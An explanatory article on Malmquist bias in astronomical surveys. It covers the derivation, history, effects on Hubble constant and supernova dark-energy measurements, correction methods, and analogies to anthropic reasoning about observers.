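# Malmquist bias and reasoning from selected observations

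## What is Malmquist bias, and how large is it?

Malmquist bias is the over-representation of intrinsically bright objects in any survey that records only what looks bright enough from Earth. It is named after Gunnar Malmquist (1893–1982), a Swedish astronomer who worked out its general mathematical form in the early 1920s. The bias is a selection effect, a difference between a sample and its population that arises because some members are more likely than others to be recorded. It affects almost every catalogue of stars and galaxies, because every telescope has a limit to how faint an object it can detect.

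The naked-eye sky is the most familiar case. About 6,000 stars are visible without a telescope, and according to UCF's online textbook chapter *The Stars*, only about 50 of them are intrinsically fainter than the Sun. Within 21 light-years, by contrast, the same chapter lists 94 stars of type M (dim red dwarfs) and only three stars much more luminous than the Sun. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is too dim to see without a telescope. Anyone who took the visible stars for a fair sample would conclude that the Sun is a dim star, although it outshines most of its neighbours.

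### Brightness, distance and volume

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which smaller numbers mean brighter objects and 5 magnitudes are a factor of 100. Apparent magnitude, m, is how bright an object looks from Earth. Absolute magnitude, M, is how bright it would look from a standard distance of 10 parsecs (about 33 light-years), and so measures its intrinsic brightness, or luminosity. The Dutch astronomer Jacobus Kapteyn introduced the term in 1902, and the International Astronomical Union ratified it twenty years later, as *The Introduction of Absolute Magnitude (1902 - 1922)* (2006) recounts. If no dust lies in the way, the two magnitudes differ by an amount that depends only on the distance d in parsecs:

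m − M = 5 log₁₀(d / 10)

An astronomer who knows M can therefore use m to calculate the distance. A standard candle is a class of objects whose intrinsic brightness astronomers take as known.

In practice the members of a class are never all equally bright. Their luminosity function is the distribution of intrinsic brightness among all objects of the class in a given volume of space. The natural way to measure it would be with a volume-limited sample, which contains everything within a fixed distance, whatever its brightness. What a telescope most easily yields is a flux-limited sample: everything that looks brighter than a fixed limit, whatever its distance. ("Flux" is the light that arrives per unit area. Many papers say "magnitude-limited" instead.)

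These samples differ because a flux-limited survey covers a larger volume for more luminous stars. Light from a star of luminosity L spreads over a sphere whose area grows as the square of the distance, so the flux at distance d is L/(4πd²). This flux falls to the survey's limit at a distance proportional to the square root of L. The volume within which the star is detectable is proportional to the cube of that distance, and hence to L to the power 3/2.

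Teach Astronomy's *Properties of Stars* gives two examples. A star five times as luminous as the Sun is visible 2.24 times as far away, and so through about 11 times the volume. A star with a tenth of the Sun's luminosity is visible only 0.32 times as far away, so a survey undercounts such stars by a factor of more than 30 relative to stars like the Sun. The chapter also cites the Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung, who compared luminous stars to whales and dim ones to fish, because whales are visible from far away but a given volume of water holds far more fish.

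A larger contrast in luminosity produces a larger bias. Suppose that stars are spread evenly through space and that one in 1,000 is 100 times as luminous as the rest. The luminous stars are visible 10 times as far away, and so through 1,000 times the volume. A survey that detects 999 ordinary stars will also detect about 1,000 luminous ones, so a class that makes up a thousandth of the population makes up half of the sample. The average luminosity is about 1.1 times that of an ordinary star in the population, but about 50 times in the sample.

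The real sky is close to this toy case. In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, a paper mainly about the search for extraterrestrial civilisations, Kipping (2025) notes that about a third of naked-eye stars are evolved giants (old stars that have swollen and brightened), although fewer than one star in a hundred is a giant. To go from 1% to a third, giants must be visible throughout a volume about 50 times larger than other stars are, which requires them to be about 14 times as luminous. Giants outshine a typical red dwarf by far more than that, but the non-giants we see with the naked eye are also a selected group, which leaves out the red dwarfs.

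Behind all of these cases is one rule, which Rix, Hogg and colleagues (2021), in *Selection Functions in Astronomical Data Modeling*, state in general form. The catalogue that an astronomer should expect is the population multiplied by the selection function, which is the probability that an object with given properties enters the sample:

expected number in catalogue = number in population × probability of detection

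For a sharp flux limit, the probability of selection is 1 above the limit and 0 below it. If objects fill space evenly, summing this probability over all distances gives each luminosity a weight proportional to the volume in which it is visible. Rix and colleagues point out that hardly any survey is simply flux-limited. For example, the completeness of the catalogue from Gaia, a European space telescope, varies across the sky in complicated ways with the telescope's scanning pattern and the crowding of stars. They also stress that the selection function has to cover objects that are absent from the catalogue, and that astronomers need it just as much when a long search finds only one object or none.

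Their worked example shows how much the weighting can matter. They took about 100,000 presumed white dwarfs (the dim, burnt-out cores of dead stars) from Gaia's catalogue and estimated how many of each luminosity and colour a given volume of space holds. The estimated densities differed from those in the raw catalogue by orders of magnitude, and the peak of the distribution moved by four magnitudes, a factor of about 40 in luminosity.

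### The size of the shift

For a standard candle the same rule gives an exact answer. Suppose that the luminosity function is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean M₀ and dispersion (standard deviation) σ, and that the objects fill space evenly:

number per unit volume ∝ exp[−(M − M₀)² / 2σ²]

With a limiting apparent magnitude m_lim, an object of absolute magnitude M is visible out to 10^[0.2(m_lim − M) + 1] parsecs. Cubing that distance turns the 0.2 into 0.6, so the visible volume is proportional to 10^(−0.6M). Since 0.6 × ln 10 = 1.382, this is the same as exp(−1.382M). The sample is the product of the two expressions, and completing the square in the exponent gives

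number in sample ∝ exp[−(M − M₀ + 1.382σ²)² / 2σ²]

This is again a Gaussian with dispersion σ, but its mean is now M₀ − 1.382σ². The sample is on average 1.382σ² magnitudes brighter than the population, and the shift can't be detected from the shape of its distribution.

The limit m_lim drops out because it multiplies every volume by the same factor. A more sensitive telescope detects more objects of every luminosity, but the bias stays the same. *Mathematics of Statistical Parallax and the Local Distance Scale* concludes from this that the same correction applies to every sub-sample with a fixed magnitude limit, even one containing a single object.

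When σ = 0.5, the detected objects are on average 0.35 magnitudes brighter than the population's mean, M₀. An astronomer who assumes that their mean is M₀ will place them too close, at about 85% of their true distance.

| Dispersion σ (magnitudes) | Shift in mean M (magnitudes) | Error in distance if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | under 1% too short |
| 0.3 | −0.12 | 6% too short |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 15% too short |
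| 1.0 | −1.38 | 47% too short |

The bias grows with the square of the scatter, so a standard candle with half the scatter has a quarter of the bias. This is much of the reason astronomers value standard candles with little scatter.

Measured values are of the same order. For red giants, *Calibration of RAVE distances to a large sample of Hipparcos stars* (2013) puts the shift at about −0.15 magnitudes, based on a comparison with giants whose distances were accurate to 10%, but notes that this cut was probably too loose to reveal the full effect. According to the same paper, the error arises when an astronomer calibrates on a volume-limited sample and applies the result to a flux-limited one, but not when both samples are flux-limited.

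### Eddington's test and Malmquist's formula

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington derived the 1.382σ² shift in 1914, in *Stellar Movements and the Structure of the Universe*. He was puzzling over a recent proposal by Hertzsprung and the American astronomer Henry Norris Russell that stars come in two kinds, luminous "giants" and faint "dwarfs". The gap between the two was widest among red stars of type M, at about 11 magnitudes, or a factor of 25,000 in luminosity.

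Eddington saw that selection might have produced the gap. Teerikorpi (2015) recounts in *Eddington-Malmquist bias in a cosmological context* that astronomers had measured distances mostly for stars picked because they looked bright or seemed to be near. Stars picked by nearness approximate a volume-limited sample, whose luminosities cluster around M₀, while the luminosities of stars picked by brightness cluster around M₀ − 1.382σ². A single population sampled in both ways would look like two groups.

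The formula was first used to test this suspicion. For selection alone to produce a gap of 11 magnitudes, 1.382σ² has to equal 11, so σ must be about 2.8. Russell had found a dispersion of only 1.14 magnitudes, which would produce a gap of 1.8. Selection was therefore present but much too weak to explain the observed gap. Eddington cautioned that Russell's figure was an average over all types of star, so the luminosities alone did not quite settle the matter. But other evidence, such as the very different densities of stars in eclipsing pairs, also pointed to a real division, and he judged the case for two groups to be very strong. Later astronomy has confirmed the division.

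Malmquist, then at Lund, took up the problem in papers of 1920 and 1922 on how to recover the luminosity function of A-type stars, and acknowledged that Eddington already had the result for stars spread evenly through space. Popular accounts tend to shorten this history. Universe Today's *The Hardest Bias in Astronomy*, for example, dates Malmquist's first discussion of the effect to 1922, eight years after Eddington's book and two years after Malmquist's own first paper. Teerikorpi prefers the name "Eddington-Malmquist bias". Astronomers also use Malmquist's name for a related effect that changes with distance.

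What Malmquist added was freedom from the assumption of even density. Let a(m) be the number of objects in the sky at each apparent magnitude. Then the mean absolute magnitude of the objects seen at magnitude m is

⟨M⟩ₘ = M₀ − σ² × d ln a(m)/dm

The last factor is how steeply the counts rise toward fainter magnitudes. In evenly filled space they rise as 10^(0.6m), so the factor is 1.382, which gives Eddington's result. When the counts are steep, many objects lie in the background, and the exceptionally luminous ones look as bright as ordinary objects closer by. With fewer background objects, the bias is smaller.

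If the density of stars falls with distance r as r^(−α), Teerikorpi gives the shift as (3 − α) × 0.461σ². This is two thirds of the classical value at α = 1, one third at α = 2, and zero at α = 3, where the drop in density exactly cancels the growth in volume. If the density falls faster still, the sign reverses and the sample is fainter on average than the population.

The case α = 3 matters in practice because the Milky Way's halo, the sparse cloud of old stars around its disc, thins out at roughly that rate. In star counts that reached into the halo, *Starcounts Redivivus. IV. Density Laws Through Photometric Parallaxes* found that the bias barely affected the most distant stars, whose counts level off at faint magnitudes, while nearer stars needed larger corrections. *Distances and absolute magnitudes from trigonometric parallaxes* calculated the bias for stars in the Galaxy's disc, assuming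 that their density falls off exponentially with a scale height of 200 parsecs, and found that it differs from the classical value. The paper advises against applying the classical correction blindly.

Malmquist showed in 1936 that his version of the formula still holds when dust dims the starlight, and Teerikorpi extended it to an expanding universe. Dust and expansion both change the counts a(m), but they affect the formula only through the slope of those counts. For a candle with σ = 0.4, the classical shift is −0.22 magnitudes. At apparent magnitude 22, Teerikorpi calculates a shift of −0.08 in a flat universe that contains only matter and −0.15 in one that contains only a cosmological constant (the simplest form of dark energy). The formula still requires a Gaussian luminosity function that stays the same at all distances, and Teerikorpi concedes that very luminous objects rarely, if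 ever, meet this condition. Measuring the slope of the counts accurately also takes a lot of data.

### Eddington bias

People often confuse Malmquist bias with Eddington bias, which Eddington described in 1913. In Eddington bias, random measurement error distorts a measured distribution.

Malmquist bias arises because faint objects outnumber bright ones. In evenly filled space the counts roughly quadruple with each magnitude, so for every 1,000 stars of apparent magnitude 15 there are about 4,000 of magnitude 16 and 250 of magnitude 14. Suppose an instrument makes a tenth of all stars seem one magnitude too bright and another tenth one magnitude too faint. Although the errors are equally common in both directions, magnitude 15 gains 400 stars from the fainter group and only 25 from the brighter one, while losing 200 of its own. Of the 1,225 stars that the instrument places there, a third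 are really fainter, and the average true magnitude is about 15.3. A catalogue with a cut at magnitude 15 will therefore include many fainter stars that were measured as too bright.

Fu (2025), in *Mitigating Eddington and Malmquist Biases in Latent-Inclination Regression of the Tully-Fisher Relation*, attributes the confusion between the two biases to the coincidence that they share a formula. For identical objects spread evenly through space and measured with an error of σ magnitudes, Eddington bias is 1.382σ². Malmquist bias for a standard candle has the same expression, but there σ is the candle's intrinsic dispersion rather than the measurement error. Perfect instruments would therefore eliminate Eddington bias but not Malmquist bias. If all the objects were equally luminous, there would be no Malmquist bias, but measurement errors would still lift faint objects over the cut. Most real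 surveys have both biases.

Measuring the same objects again distinguishes the two effects. Stars that are in a catalogue because of Malmquist bias really are luminous, so they will look just as luminous the second time, while stars that are there because an error made them look brighter will, on average, turn out fainter. But remeasuring only the catalogued objects does not remove all of the bias. *Self-similar scaling and evolution in the galaxy cluster X-ray Luminosity-Temperature relation* (2011) points out that the number of objects in the sample stays biased unless astronomers also remeasure the objects that fell below the limit and select the sample again.

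## How has it affected measurements of the universe, and how is it corrected?

Malmquist bias has caused the most trouble in measurements of the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe. Galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distance, and the Hubble constant, H, is the speed divided by the distance, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a million parsecs). The speed comes from a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light, which doesn't depend on how luminous the galaxy is. The distance has usually come from a standard candle, so an error in the candle's assumed luminosity causes an error in H. Distances that are 10% too short make H about 11% too high.

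### Two kinds of bias

In *Biases of the First and Second Kind* (1997), part of a long review of distance measurements, Teerikorpi distinguishes two kinds of Malmquist bias. The first arises when an astronomer takes all the galaxies with the same inferred distance and asks how far away they really are. The second arises when the astronomer takes all the galaxies at the same true distance and asks what distances the standard candle gives for them. The names "classical" for the first and "distance-dependent" for the second are easier to remember.

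The classical bias, described by Eddington's and Malmquist's formulas, arises because luminous galaxies from further away outnumber dim ones from nearby at any inferred distance. If galaxies fill space evenly, all inferred distances are too short by the same fraction, and H is too high by the same amount everywhere. Otherwise, the error varies with distance and direction, and astronomers can mistake it for real motion. *Situations Where the First or General Malmquist Bias Appears* (1997), from the same review, lists several apparent streams of galaxies that may be partly due to this error, including the flow towards the "Great Attractor".

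The distance-dependent bias comes from the survey's brightness limit. A survey detects every nearby member of a class, but it misses the faint members farther away, and beyond some distance it detects only the exceptionally luminous ones. An astronomer who assigns these the average luminosity of the class will underestimate their distances.

Suppose the luminosity of a type of standard candle has a dispersion of 0.5 magnitudes, and the true value of H is 70. Let D be the distance at which a candle of average luminosity is just bright enough for the survey to detect.

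| True distance | Share of candles detected | Excess brightness of those detected (magnitudes) | Inferred H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 D | 99.9% | 0.00 | 70 |
| 1.0 D | 50% | 0.40 | 84 |
| 1.5 D | 4% | 1.08 | 115 |
| 2.0 D | 0.1% | 1.65 | 149 |

Beyond some distance D, a candle of average luminosity is too faint for the survey to detect. Because distances are inferred by assuming that each candle has average luminosity, no inferred distance can exceed D, and the survey underestimates the distance of every galaxy it detects beyond D. The candle seems to become more luminous with distance and the expansion rate seems to double, although neither has changed.

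This effect has been mistaken for evidence about cosmology at least once. *Situations Where the Second Malmquist Bias Is Important* (1997) reports that in 1962 an astronomer named Hawkins interpreted the brightnesses and redshifts of galaxies as showing that redshift grows with the square of distance, which would fit a static universe where gravity causes the redshift. But a survey of an expanding universe produces roughly the same curve as it moves from distances where it detects every galaxy to distances where it detects only the brightest.

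### The dispute over the Hubble constant

Correcting for the bias does not guarantee an accurate result. In 1936 the American astronomer Edwin Hubble used the brightest stars in galaxies as standard candles. He took their mean absolute magnitude and dispersion from a nearby sample and applied Malmquist's formula for objects spread evenly through space. He obtained an H of 526, more than seven times the modern value of about 70.

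Much of the excess came from errors in the distances to the nearby galaxies that he used for calibration. Malmquist's formula can't correct these errors because it takes the mean absolute magnitude as an input. The correction also required that galaxies be evenly distributed and that those in his sample had been selected by the apparent brightness of their brightest stars. *The Classical Malmquist Bias* (1997) uses the case to show how much depends on such assumptions.

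By the 1970s estimates of H had fallen considerably, but they still differed by a factor of two. The French-born astronomer Gérard de Vaucouleurs favoured a value near 100, while Allan Sandage, an American, and Gustav Tammann, from Switzerland, favoured one near 50. Malmquist bias was one of the main things they disagreed about.

De Vaucouleurs published a curved relation between velocity and distance in 1972. Teerikorpi's 1975 work on spiral galaxies led to the proposal that a Malmquist-type bias had produced the curve. In 1980, Tammann and colleagues wrote that an author who finds the Hubble constant increasing with distance has proved only that "he has neglected the Malmquist effect", and that this suspicion stands until the author disproves it.

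The evidence came from sorting spiral galaxies into classes by average luminosity. In each class, H is constant out to some distance and then rises, but the rise starts closer to us in the dimmer classes. A detection limit would produce this pattern, since dim galaxies drop out of a survey at shorter distances. A real change in the expansion rate would start at the same distance in every class.

De Vaucouleurs compared distances from several separate indicators. *Situations Where the Second Malmquist Bias Is Important* points out that agreement between them does not rule out a serious error, because every indicator loses its faint members in the same way.

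Measurements from clusters of galaxies can also be biased, because a survey misses the fainter members of a distant cluster. De Vaucouleurs and Harold Corwin, among others, held that clusters have no Malmquist bias, because their members are all at the same distance and there is no larger volume behind them. This is a good argument against the classical bias, but not against the distance-dependent one, which comes from the missing members. In the 1980s clusters gave higher values of H than the corrected values from other galaxies, and by 1988 three groups had traced the difference to this bias.

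Teerikorpi took part in this argument, and the review largely agrees with Sandage and Tammann about the bias. The bias they described was real, but later measurements settled near 70, well above their value. Showing that a bias exists is easier than calculating its size, because the direct calculation needs the candle's dispersion and the correct distance scale, and the distance scale was in dispute. Lecture notes from the University of Alabama cite a 1996 remark by the astronomer Virginia Trimble that any large gathering of cosmologists will include someone who thinks another person in the room doesn't understand the Malmquist effect.

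### Three methods of correction

The simplest correction is to cut the sample until it is volume-limited. The astronomer chooses the faintest absolute magnitude of interest, calculates the distance at which such an object would be just bright enough for the survey to detect, and discards everything beyond that distance. This requires knowing the survey's brightness limit and measuring distances without using the objects as standard candles, usually from redshifts.

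In the earlier example of two classes of star, luminous stars made up one in 1,000 of the population but half of the sample. Limiting the sample to the distance within which ordinary stars are visible keeps all 999 ordinary stars and, on average, one of the 1,000 luminous stars. This corrects the proportion, but the estimate for luminous stars then depends on a single object, and more than a third of such surveys would contain none.

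Weighting keeps the whole sample. Each object counts not as 1 but as 1/V_max, where V_max is the volume within which the survey could have detected it. The number of objects per unit volume in a given range of luminosity is then

Φ = Σ (1 / V_max)

with the sum running over all the detected objects in that range. In the example, let V_max be 1 for an ordinary star and 1,000 for a luminous one. The ordinary stars add up to 999 and the luminous ones to 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1, which is again the true ratio. This time 1,000 luminous stars support the estimate, so its random error is about 3%.

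The weights can be very unequal. In a catalogue of about 1,300 bright galaxies, the volumes differ by a factor of up to about a million, according to the University of Alabama notes. The number of galaxies in the catalogue falls at absolute magnitudes fainter than −21.5, while the number in a given volume of space keeps rising.

Weighting assumes that objects are spread evenly through space, which can be tested. For each object, let V be the volume of a sphere centred on Earth that just reaches it. If the sample is complete and the objects are evenly spread, the average of V/V_max is 1/2. A lower average usually means that the survey has missed distant objects. A higher one almost always means that the objects were more common in the past, as quasars (extremely luminous galactic nuclei) were. Weighting cannot correct for a class of objects that the survey missed entirely, because it only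 multiplies the counts of objects that were detected.

When selection is too complicated for a single V_max, astronomers simulate the whole survey. Vincenzi, Kessler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the DES-SN5YR and Pantheon+ SN cosmology analyses*, describe how this works for supernovae:

1. They generate a large artificial population with known distances and a realistic spread of luminosities, colours, durations and host galaxies.
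2. They apply the telescope's schedule, its noise and the survey's selection function, and discard whatever the survey would have missed.
3. They infer the distances of the remaining supernovae exactly as they would for real ones.
4. They group these supernovae by redshift, colour, duration and the mass of the host galaxy, and calculate how far the inferred distances in each group are from the true ones on average.
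5. They subtract that average error from the distance of every real supernova with the same properties.

This method can handle almost any selection function, but the astronomer has to supply the true population, including the part the survey can't detect. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, tested it on 25 simulated samples and recovered the input matter density of 0.315 to within 0.002. That is a good check of the software, but it can't show that real supernovae resemble the simulated ones, so they also compared the two sets' redshifts, colours and other properties and found good agreement. They dropped 30 real supernovae that had no valid correction, some because too few simulated ones had similar properties.

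### Supernovae and dark energy

These corrections are now most important in the study of dark energy, the name for whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion. In the simplest theory, dark energy is a cosmological constant, which never changes. Since 2024, combined measurements have provided tentative evidence that it varies over time.

*Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (Truong, Aldering and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peak luminosities of Type Ia supernovae, which are exploding white dwarfs, have a scatter of 0.4 magnitudes. This falls to about 0.15 once astronomers adjust for colour and for how quickly the explosion fades. By the classical formula, the smaller scatter reduces the Malmquist bias from 0.22 magnitudes to 0.03. That is still too large, because cosmologists now need an accuracy of about 0.01 magnitudes.

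The other evidence comes from the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light in the universe) and from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies. The strength of the combined result depends on the choice of supernovae. With DESI's first data, the preference for changing dark energy was 2.5σ with Pantheon+, a compilation of about 1,550 supernovae from many surveys. It was 3.9σ with the five-year sample of the Dark Energy Survey (DES), which has about 1,600 supernovae of its own and 194 nearby ones from other surveys. (Here σ measures statistical significance, and physicists usually ask for 5σ before claiming a discovery.)

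Efstathiou (2024), in *Evolving Dark Energy or Supernovae Systematics?*, compared the supernovae that appear in both samples. The two catalogues nearly agreed on the distant ones but differed by about 0.05 magnitudes on most of the nearby ones, which left an offset of about 0.04 magnitudes between near and far. This offset matters because cosmologists use only relative distances; a uniform difference would have had no effect. When Efstathiou subtracted 0.04 magnitudes from the nearby supernovae in the DES sample, the sample no longer favored changing dark energy.

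Vincenzi and colleagues, who belong to the DES team, reproduced the offset, at 0.042 magnitudes, and broke it down:

| Source of the offset | Magnitudes |
|---|---|
| Improved model of the scatter between supernovae | 0.008 |
| Improved masses of host galaxies | 0.010 |
| Different selection functions | 0.016 |
| Unexplained | 0.008 |

The selection functions differ because Pantheon+ contains only about 200 DES supernovae, the brightest ones, for which astronomers had taken a spectrum during the explosion. That sample needs a large correction, while the five-year sample is much more complete and needs a smaller one. Each correction is an average over a sample, so the same supernova has a different corrected distance in each catalogue, and both can be right. Vincenzi and colleagues conclude that comparing individual supernovae across the two catalogues is misleading. They also find that returning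 to the older scatter model and host masses lowers the significance of the DES result only from 3.9σ to 3.3σ.

Efstathiou replied in a revised version that this explanation is "not entirely satisfactory". He objected that it attributes much of the offset to two poorly understood parts of the modelling, which are also used in the simulated bias corrections, and that nobody had tested those corrections by an independent method. The objection seems fair, since Vincenzi and colleagues themselves name the modelling of scatter and host galaxies within the bias corrections as the largest source of systematic error in the field.

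Ormondroyd, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic or Systematic?*, left Pantheon+ out and let the offset vary freely in the DES sample. A model with a cosmological constant and an offset explained the data better than one with changing dark energy and no offset. Their fit can't identify the cause of the offset, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fully account for selection effects.

DESI's second set of data raised the significance of the DES evidence for changing dark energy to 4.2σ. The DES team then reanalysed its supernovae, and Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025) reported 3.2σ in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*. They put the odds in favour of changing dark energy at about 5 to 1, which they class as weak evidence.

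Most of this fall came from a new calibration of the telescopes' filters and a retrained model of how supernovae brighten and fade, and a smaller part came from newer data on the microwave background. Better treatment of Malmquist bias did not cause it. The team did find an error that had entered through the bias corrections, because an approximate dust formula that is accurate for the Milky Way failed for some of the dust in the simulated galaxies. But fixing that error alone strengthened the case that dark energy changes over time by 0.3σ.

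In September 2026, Camilleri and colleagues combined the Pantheon+ and DES supernovae into one sample of 2,884, using the same modelling, selection rules and bias corrections throughout. They found a 3.3σ or 3.1σ preference for changing dark energy, depending on the statistical method, but again only a weak preference using the Bayesian measure. The gap between the two catalogues no longer matters much, but the combined result still relies on simulated corrections.

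Truong and colleagues propose a survey that would avoid the need for Malmquist bias corrections. From 2027, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile would find supernovae, and DESI would take their spectra near peak brightness. One year should yield a volume-limited sample of 2,300 supernovae with redshifts below 0.3. If the survey detects every supernova in that volume, there will be no Malmquist bias to correct. The team forecasts a result beyond 5σ if the current best estimates hold.

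Usable spectra are harder to get than detections, so a survey can detect a faint supernova and still fail to get a usable spectrum of it. Truong and colleagues note that another planned programme will start to favour luminous supernovae in this way at redshifts above 0.15. DESI reduces the problem by adjusting its exposures to the observing conditions.

### What makes correction possible

All these methods depend on a known detection limit, which lets astronomers work out whether a survey would have recorded a given object, including one that isn't in the catalogue. The limit is harder to establish when people choose which objects to follow up, as with the early DES spectra, but astronomers can still model it from the survey's records.

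Because the geometry is known, the survey's brightness limit determines how much space it has covered for objects of each luminosity. Redshifts give distances that don't depend on the standard candle.

Finally, a deeper survey can check the result. According to the University of Alabama notes, searching much deeper than necessary is always safe but seldom possible. Even a moderately deeper survey provides a sharp test, because the distance where the bias begins depends on the survey's brightness limit. If H seems to climb beyond a certain distance only because faint galaxies are missing, the climb will start twice as far away in a survey that reaches 1.5 magnitudes fainter, whereas a real climb will start at the same distance as before.

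## Does the same reasoning apply to arguments from our own existence?

Some evidence reaches us only because we exist. Nobody could discover that life never arose on Earth, or that an asteroid killed all their ancestors. Arguments that start from our existence therefore rely on a filtered sample, like an astronomer's catalogue of bright stars.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins *Anthropic Bias* (2002), his book about such arguments, with an example from Eddington, though not from Eddington's work on stars. Someone catches a hundred fish from a pond, all more than six inches long. If the net can't hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence that the pond has none.

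Bostrom's index has no entry for Malmquist, but other writers make the comparison. The astronomer Milan Ćirković's chapter *Observation selection effects and global catastrophic risks* (2008) lists Malmquist bias among the selection effects that scientists have modelled mathematically, and then turns to Bostrom's theory. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses Malmquist bias alongside the fishing net example.

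### Two kinds of filter

Bostrom distinguishes two ways data can be filtered. First, an instrument such as a fishing net or a postal survey misses part of what it is supposed to sample. Second, all data require somebody to have them. Bostrom calls a bias that comes from this second requirement an observation selection effect. He proposes that an effect counts as one only if modelling it requires a theory of observation selection.

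Bostrom applies the test to a story told by Francis Bacon. A man in a temple sees a picture of people who made vows to the gods and then survived a shipwreck, and he asks where the pictures are of those who drowned after their vows. This is an ordinary selection effect even though the drowned can't report what happened to them, because anyone could have noticed that they were missing.

By the same test, Malmquist bias does not depend on the existence of observers. Its size depends on the scatter in luminosity and on how objects are distributed in space, and an unattended camera would produce the same skewed catalogue. The 2008 chapter and the 2013 book both call it an "observational" selection effect, using the term more loosely than Bostrom does.

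The difference matters because people can often recover what an ordinary filter removed. One of Bostrom's examples is the high return on shares over the past century. Most of the data come from the American and British stock exchanges, which have unbroken records partly because neither country suffered the wars and revolutions that destroyed exchanges elsewhere. The economists Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann tried to measure this bias by piecing together the surviving records of other exchanges.

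### The first alien civilisation

Kipping's argument about extraterrestrial civilisations directly extends the astronomy, although it may seem to belong with the philosophical cases. Kipping observes that first discoveries are often atypical. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, the spinning remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets confirmed outside the solar system by December 2025 do so. Seven of the 22 confirmed before 2000 were hot Jupiters (giant planets very close to their stars), which fewer than 1% of Sun-like stars have.

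Kipping expects the first civilisation we detect to be just as atypical, because it will be unusually "loud" and perhaps in a brief, unstable phase. The brightest signal humanity could produce now would come from a global nuclear war.

The model divides civilisations into loud ones, with luminosity L₊, and quiet ones, with luminosity L₋. As with stars, the volume in which a civilisation is detectable grows as L to the power 3/2. If civilisations are loud for a small fraction η of the time, averaged over all of them, then

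loud detections / quiet detections ≈ η × (L₊ / L₋)^(3/2)

When η is one in a million, loud civilisations make up most detections once they are more than 10,000 times as luminous as quiet ones, because 10,000 to the power 3/2 is a million.

That would take only a small share of a civilisation's energy, because the loud phase is so short. A civilisation that lasts 10,000 years would be loud for a millionth of that time, or about four days, and to be 10,000 times as luminous it would have to release 1% of its lifetime's energy in that period. This assumes that every civilisation has a loud phase. By the same formula, the share rises to about a fifth if only one civilisation in 100 has a loud phase, and to 100% if only one in 1,000 does.

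The result also depends on the power of 3/2, which assumes that civilisations are spread evenly through space in all directions. Most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a thin disc. For a search that reaches well beyond the thickness of the disc but not to other galaxies, the number of stars in range grows as the square of the distance, so detectability is proportional to L. If a civilisation releases a fixed amount of energy in a shorter burst, the shorter duration then cancels the gain in luminosity, and loud civilisations can't outnumber quiet ones among the detections. Kipping's conclusion is therefore more plausible for searches that cover only nearby stars or many galaxies.

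This argument does not depend on who is observing. If a survey found a civilisation, astronomers could work out from the survey's sensitivity how far away it could have detected civilisations with weaker signals.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

The fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth is harder to interpret. However rare intelligent life is, everyone who asks how often it evolves will be from a planet where it did. Bostrom argues that, if there are enough planets for it to have evolved somewhere, the fact that it evolved here is not evidence for whether it evolves easily or rarely on planets like ours.

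A bigger sample would not solve this. Bostrom imagines that we could use telepathy to ask every other intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life had evolved on their planet. They would all say yes, and we would learn nothing about how often it evolves. A deeper survey of galaxies helps because it picks up faint ones that the first survey missed, whereas the telepathic survey could never reach a planet without intelligent life.

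Bostrom adds that this holds only if we don't know how many aliens replied or how many planets there are. If we knew both, we could divide the number of replies by the number of planets. The replies could also be evidence about where intelligent life evolves. If all the aliens reported living on Earth-like planets, that would suggest that intelligent life rarely evolves on other kinds. A telescope that looked for signs of life on nearby planets would avoid the problem, since its sample would include planets whether or not anybody lived on them.

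Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White reject the argument because they think we need to explain why intelligent life evolved on *this* planet, which is more probable if such life evolves easily. Bostrom replies that this misdescribes the evidence, because we did not pick out Earth first and then check whether it had inhabitants.

### Two assumptions about observers

To turn this disagreement into numbers, we need a rule for how probable our own observations are on each hypothesis. There are two leading candidates:

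- The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, which is the set of observers you count as relevantly like yourself.
- The self-indication assumption tells you to treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

People who accept the second usually combine it with the first. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes the combined procedure. You assign probabilities to the hypotheses in the normal way, multiply each by the number of observers who would be in a situation indistinguishable from yours, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

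Suppose there are a billion suitable planets, and life arises on either one in 10 of them or one in a million. The two hypotheses start out equally probable. For simplicity, suppose also that every planet with life has the same number of observers, all with evidence like ours. There are then 100 million inhabited planets if life is common, and 1,000 if it is rare.

Under the self-sampling assumption, with only actual observers in the reference class, a randomly chosen observer is certain to be on a planet with life whichever hypothesis is true, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds become 100 million to 1,000, or 100,000 to 1, in favour of common life.

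The number of planets also matters. If there were only 1,000, the chance of rare life arising on at least one of them would be about one in 1,000. Our existence would then favour common life by about 1,000 to 1 even without the self-indication assumption, because if life were rare, there would probably be no observers.

Bostrom argues that cosmology needs some assumption of this kind. If the universe is infinite, random fluctuations will somewhere produce observers with every possible set of measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic microwave background as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but a theory in which it is 3.1 degrees also implies that some observers measure 2.7. We can reject that theory only by reasoning that we are unlikely to be among the few observers with such misleading evidence.

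Both assumptions have consequences that are hard to accept. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in such a room if the coin landed heads, but only one person in 100 is if it landed tails, so the self-sampling assumption gives odds of 100 to 1 for heads. The self-indication assumption starts with odds of 100 to 1 for tails, because tails creates more people, and learning your room number brings the odds back to even.

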